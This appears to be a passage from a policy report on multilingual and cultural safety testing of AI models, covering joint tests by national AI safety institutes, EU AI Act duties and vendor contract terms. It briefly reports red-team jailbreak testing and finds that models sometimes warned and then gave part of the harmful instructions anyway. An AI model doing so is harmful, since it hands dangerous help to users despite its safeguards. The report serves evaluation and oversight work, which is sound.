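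In a 2026 edition, experts from 14 countries tested the security of applications rather than models. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras was a partner in the first challenge, and IMDA wrote in 2025 that IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, was considering a similar one for more of India's regions and languages. This would be a government test of models and would not require developers to run their own.

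### Joint testing by national institutes

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes joint tests by government AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Each full set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A model judge and human annotators both marked the replies.

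Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In several languages, including Malay and Mandarin, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative because they used a single run per language and few annotators.

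The lessons about method are more useful for cultural testing than the scores. The institutes translated their prompts from English and concluded that literal translation isn't enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. They also found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided a direct no, which would seem impolite. A marker who looks for "I can't help with that" could therefore miss a Korean refusal.

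Neither Singapore's first exercise nor the joint one tested a model on a particular job, so neither can show that a hiring tool or an email assistant is fit for use. Choi and colleagues' results are also a reason not to treat good safeguards as evidence of cultural competence. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the institutes' third joint exercise, which tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

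### What developers publish

The organisers in Singapore had trouble finding out even which languages the four developers' models supported. Anthropic had published no official list, and Meta's list for Llama didn't include Korean. Models often reply in languages that their developers don't officially support, so a fluent answer doesn't show that anyone has tested the model in that language. IMDA recommended that developers clearly state how proficient their models are in each non-Western language.

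Some developers now publish scores by language. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which reports the model's tests and risks, includes results on professional translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Anthropic's documentation compares Claude's scores on a translated MMLU with its score in English. These results measure whether a model can still answer exam questions in Korean, for example, but show little about whether it can write to a Korean manager. Translation also keeps the Western bias that *Global MMLU* found in the benchmark's culturally sensitive questions.

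OpenAI's IndQA, Google's framework and Microsoft's work on Samiksha deal with culture more directly, but none sets a minimum score for using a model on a stated task.

The right limit depends on the use, and the maker of a general model doesn't know whether a customer will use it for office emails or for advice to pregnant women. But the maker knows which languages and situations it has tested, and it could publish that list with the results and the gaps.

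### Who is responsible for what

The AI Act divides duties roughly by each company's role. Article 53 requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. A company that turns the model into a hiring tool is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must define the tool's purpose, find suitable data and run the tests. An employer that uses the tool is a deployer. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions, monitor the results and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

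Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that deployers take on a provider's obligations if they rebrand a third party's system, substantially modify it or repurpose it for a high-risk use. For example, if a hotel in Lisbon pastes cover letters into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, it could have a provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply, even though it has no data set and has never written a test. Under Article 25, the chatbot's maker does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

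It makes sense for the company closest to the users to do most of the testing, because the maker of a general model can't interview every customer's staff. But that company can fix only some of the failures it finds, for example by stating the country in the system prompt or adding a program that checks verb endings. If the model is very weak in a language, or an update makes its refusals vaguer, only the maker can correct the model itself. A company that depends on someone else's model therefore needs some written commitments from the maker.

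### What a buyer could put in a contract

Under NIST's framework, organisations should have policies for the risks of third-party software and plans for when that software fails. OCC (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's framework for US bank examiners, has separate headings for a system's defined purpose, testing and vendor risk. None of its headings mentions language or culture, so a bank that wants its customer-service chatbot to suit Spanish speakers would have to add that requirement itself.

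For the email assistant in Seoul, the terms could look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafting Korean emails for all the buyer's employees, including those who learned Korean later |
| Limit | For each group of employees, at most 8 of 300 drafts to superiors depart from the *hapsyo* speech level |
| Test | The buyer chooses the cases and keeps them private, and its managers mark the drafts |
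| Disclosure | The seller lists the languages and situations it has tested, the results, and what it hasn't tested |
| Changes | The seller gives 30 days' notice of a new model or system prompt and keeps the old version available |
| Remedy | The seller fixes a breach within 30 days, or the buyer can leave without a penalty |

The limit is a number of failures because, as in a release test, an observed rate just under 5% isn't enough to show that the true rate is below 5%. With at most 8 failures allowed in 300 cases, a seller whose true failure rate was exactly 5% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time.

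A large bank can probably negotiate all six terms, but a clinic on a standard subscription can't. The maker of a general model has little reason to guarantee correct Korean verb endings to one customer. Small buyers can still ask for the disclosure, run their own test before signing, and choose a seller that gives notice of changes. Several clinics with similar patients could also share the cost of one test.

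### Should cultural testing be compulsory?

Contracts protect the buyer, who may not be the person a failure harms. A job applicant in Portugal doesn't choose the tool that ranks their letter, and will probably never learn that it ranked the letter too low because of its modest tone. The employer may not notice either, since it still gets a list of acceptable candidates. A legal duty would protect such applicants, stop careless sellers from undercutting those who pay for proper tests, and make it harder for developers to publish only favourable results.

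The first objection is cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That covers all the duties, of which cultural testing would be a small part. A provider that sells its tool to 100 employers can spread the cost at about €240 to €400 each, while an organisation that builds a tool for one small community must pay all of it. A demanding duty could therefore discourage organisations from building the systems most likely to fit local needs.

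ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the EU's Omnibus simplifies the AI Act's obligations for smaller organisations. But Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

Critics can also argue that a legal requirement would lead to box-ticking. If the law required "a cultural test" without saying more, providers could comply most easily with a trivia quiz or a set of survey questions, and buyers would learn almost nothing about the product from the resulting certificate. A requirement this vague could be worse than none, because buyers might trust the certificate and skip their own tests.

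The objection to governments defining culture is harder to rebut, because a ministry that decides the correct answers can leave out minorities or present its own policies as national values. This can happen without bad intentions. In Singapore's exercise, small groups of experts voted on their countries' main concerns, and no country had sexual orientation or disability in its top three. Neither became a named category for testing, although participants could raise other biases in an open category. If a regulator turned such a list into law, providers would have little reason to test for anything else.

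The last two objections apply mainly to laws that prescribe a particular test or the right answers. A law could instead require the provider of a high-risk system to publish the system's intended purpose and cultural requirements, who judged its answers, the pass marks, and the results for each main group of users. The state wouldn't have to decide how modest a Portuguese cover letter should be, and applicants' organisations could challenge the provider's choice of judges. Providers could still do the work badly, but it would be easier to see that a trivia quiz is a poor test for a system meant to rank job applicants.

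Article 9 already requires thresholds set in advance, so this would be a modest addition to the Act. It should apply only where a failure can seriously harm someone. An office email assistant wouldn't need it, because the people who read the drafts can complain and the employer can switch to another product.
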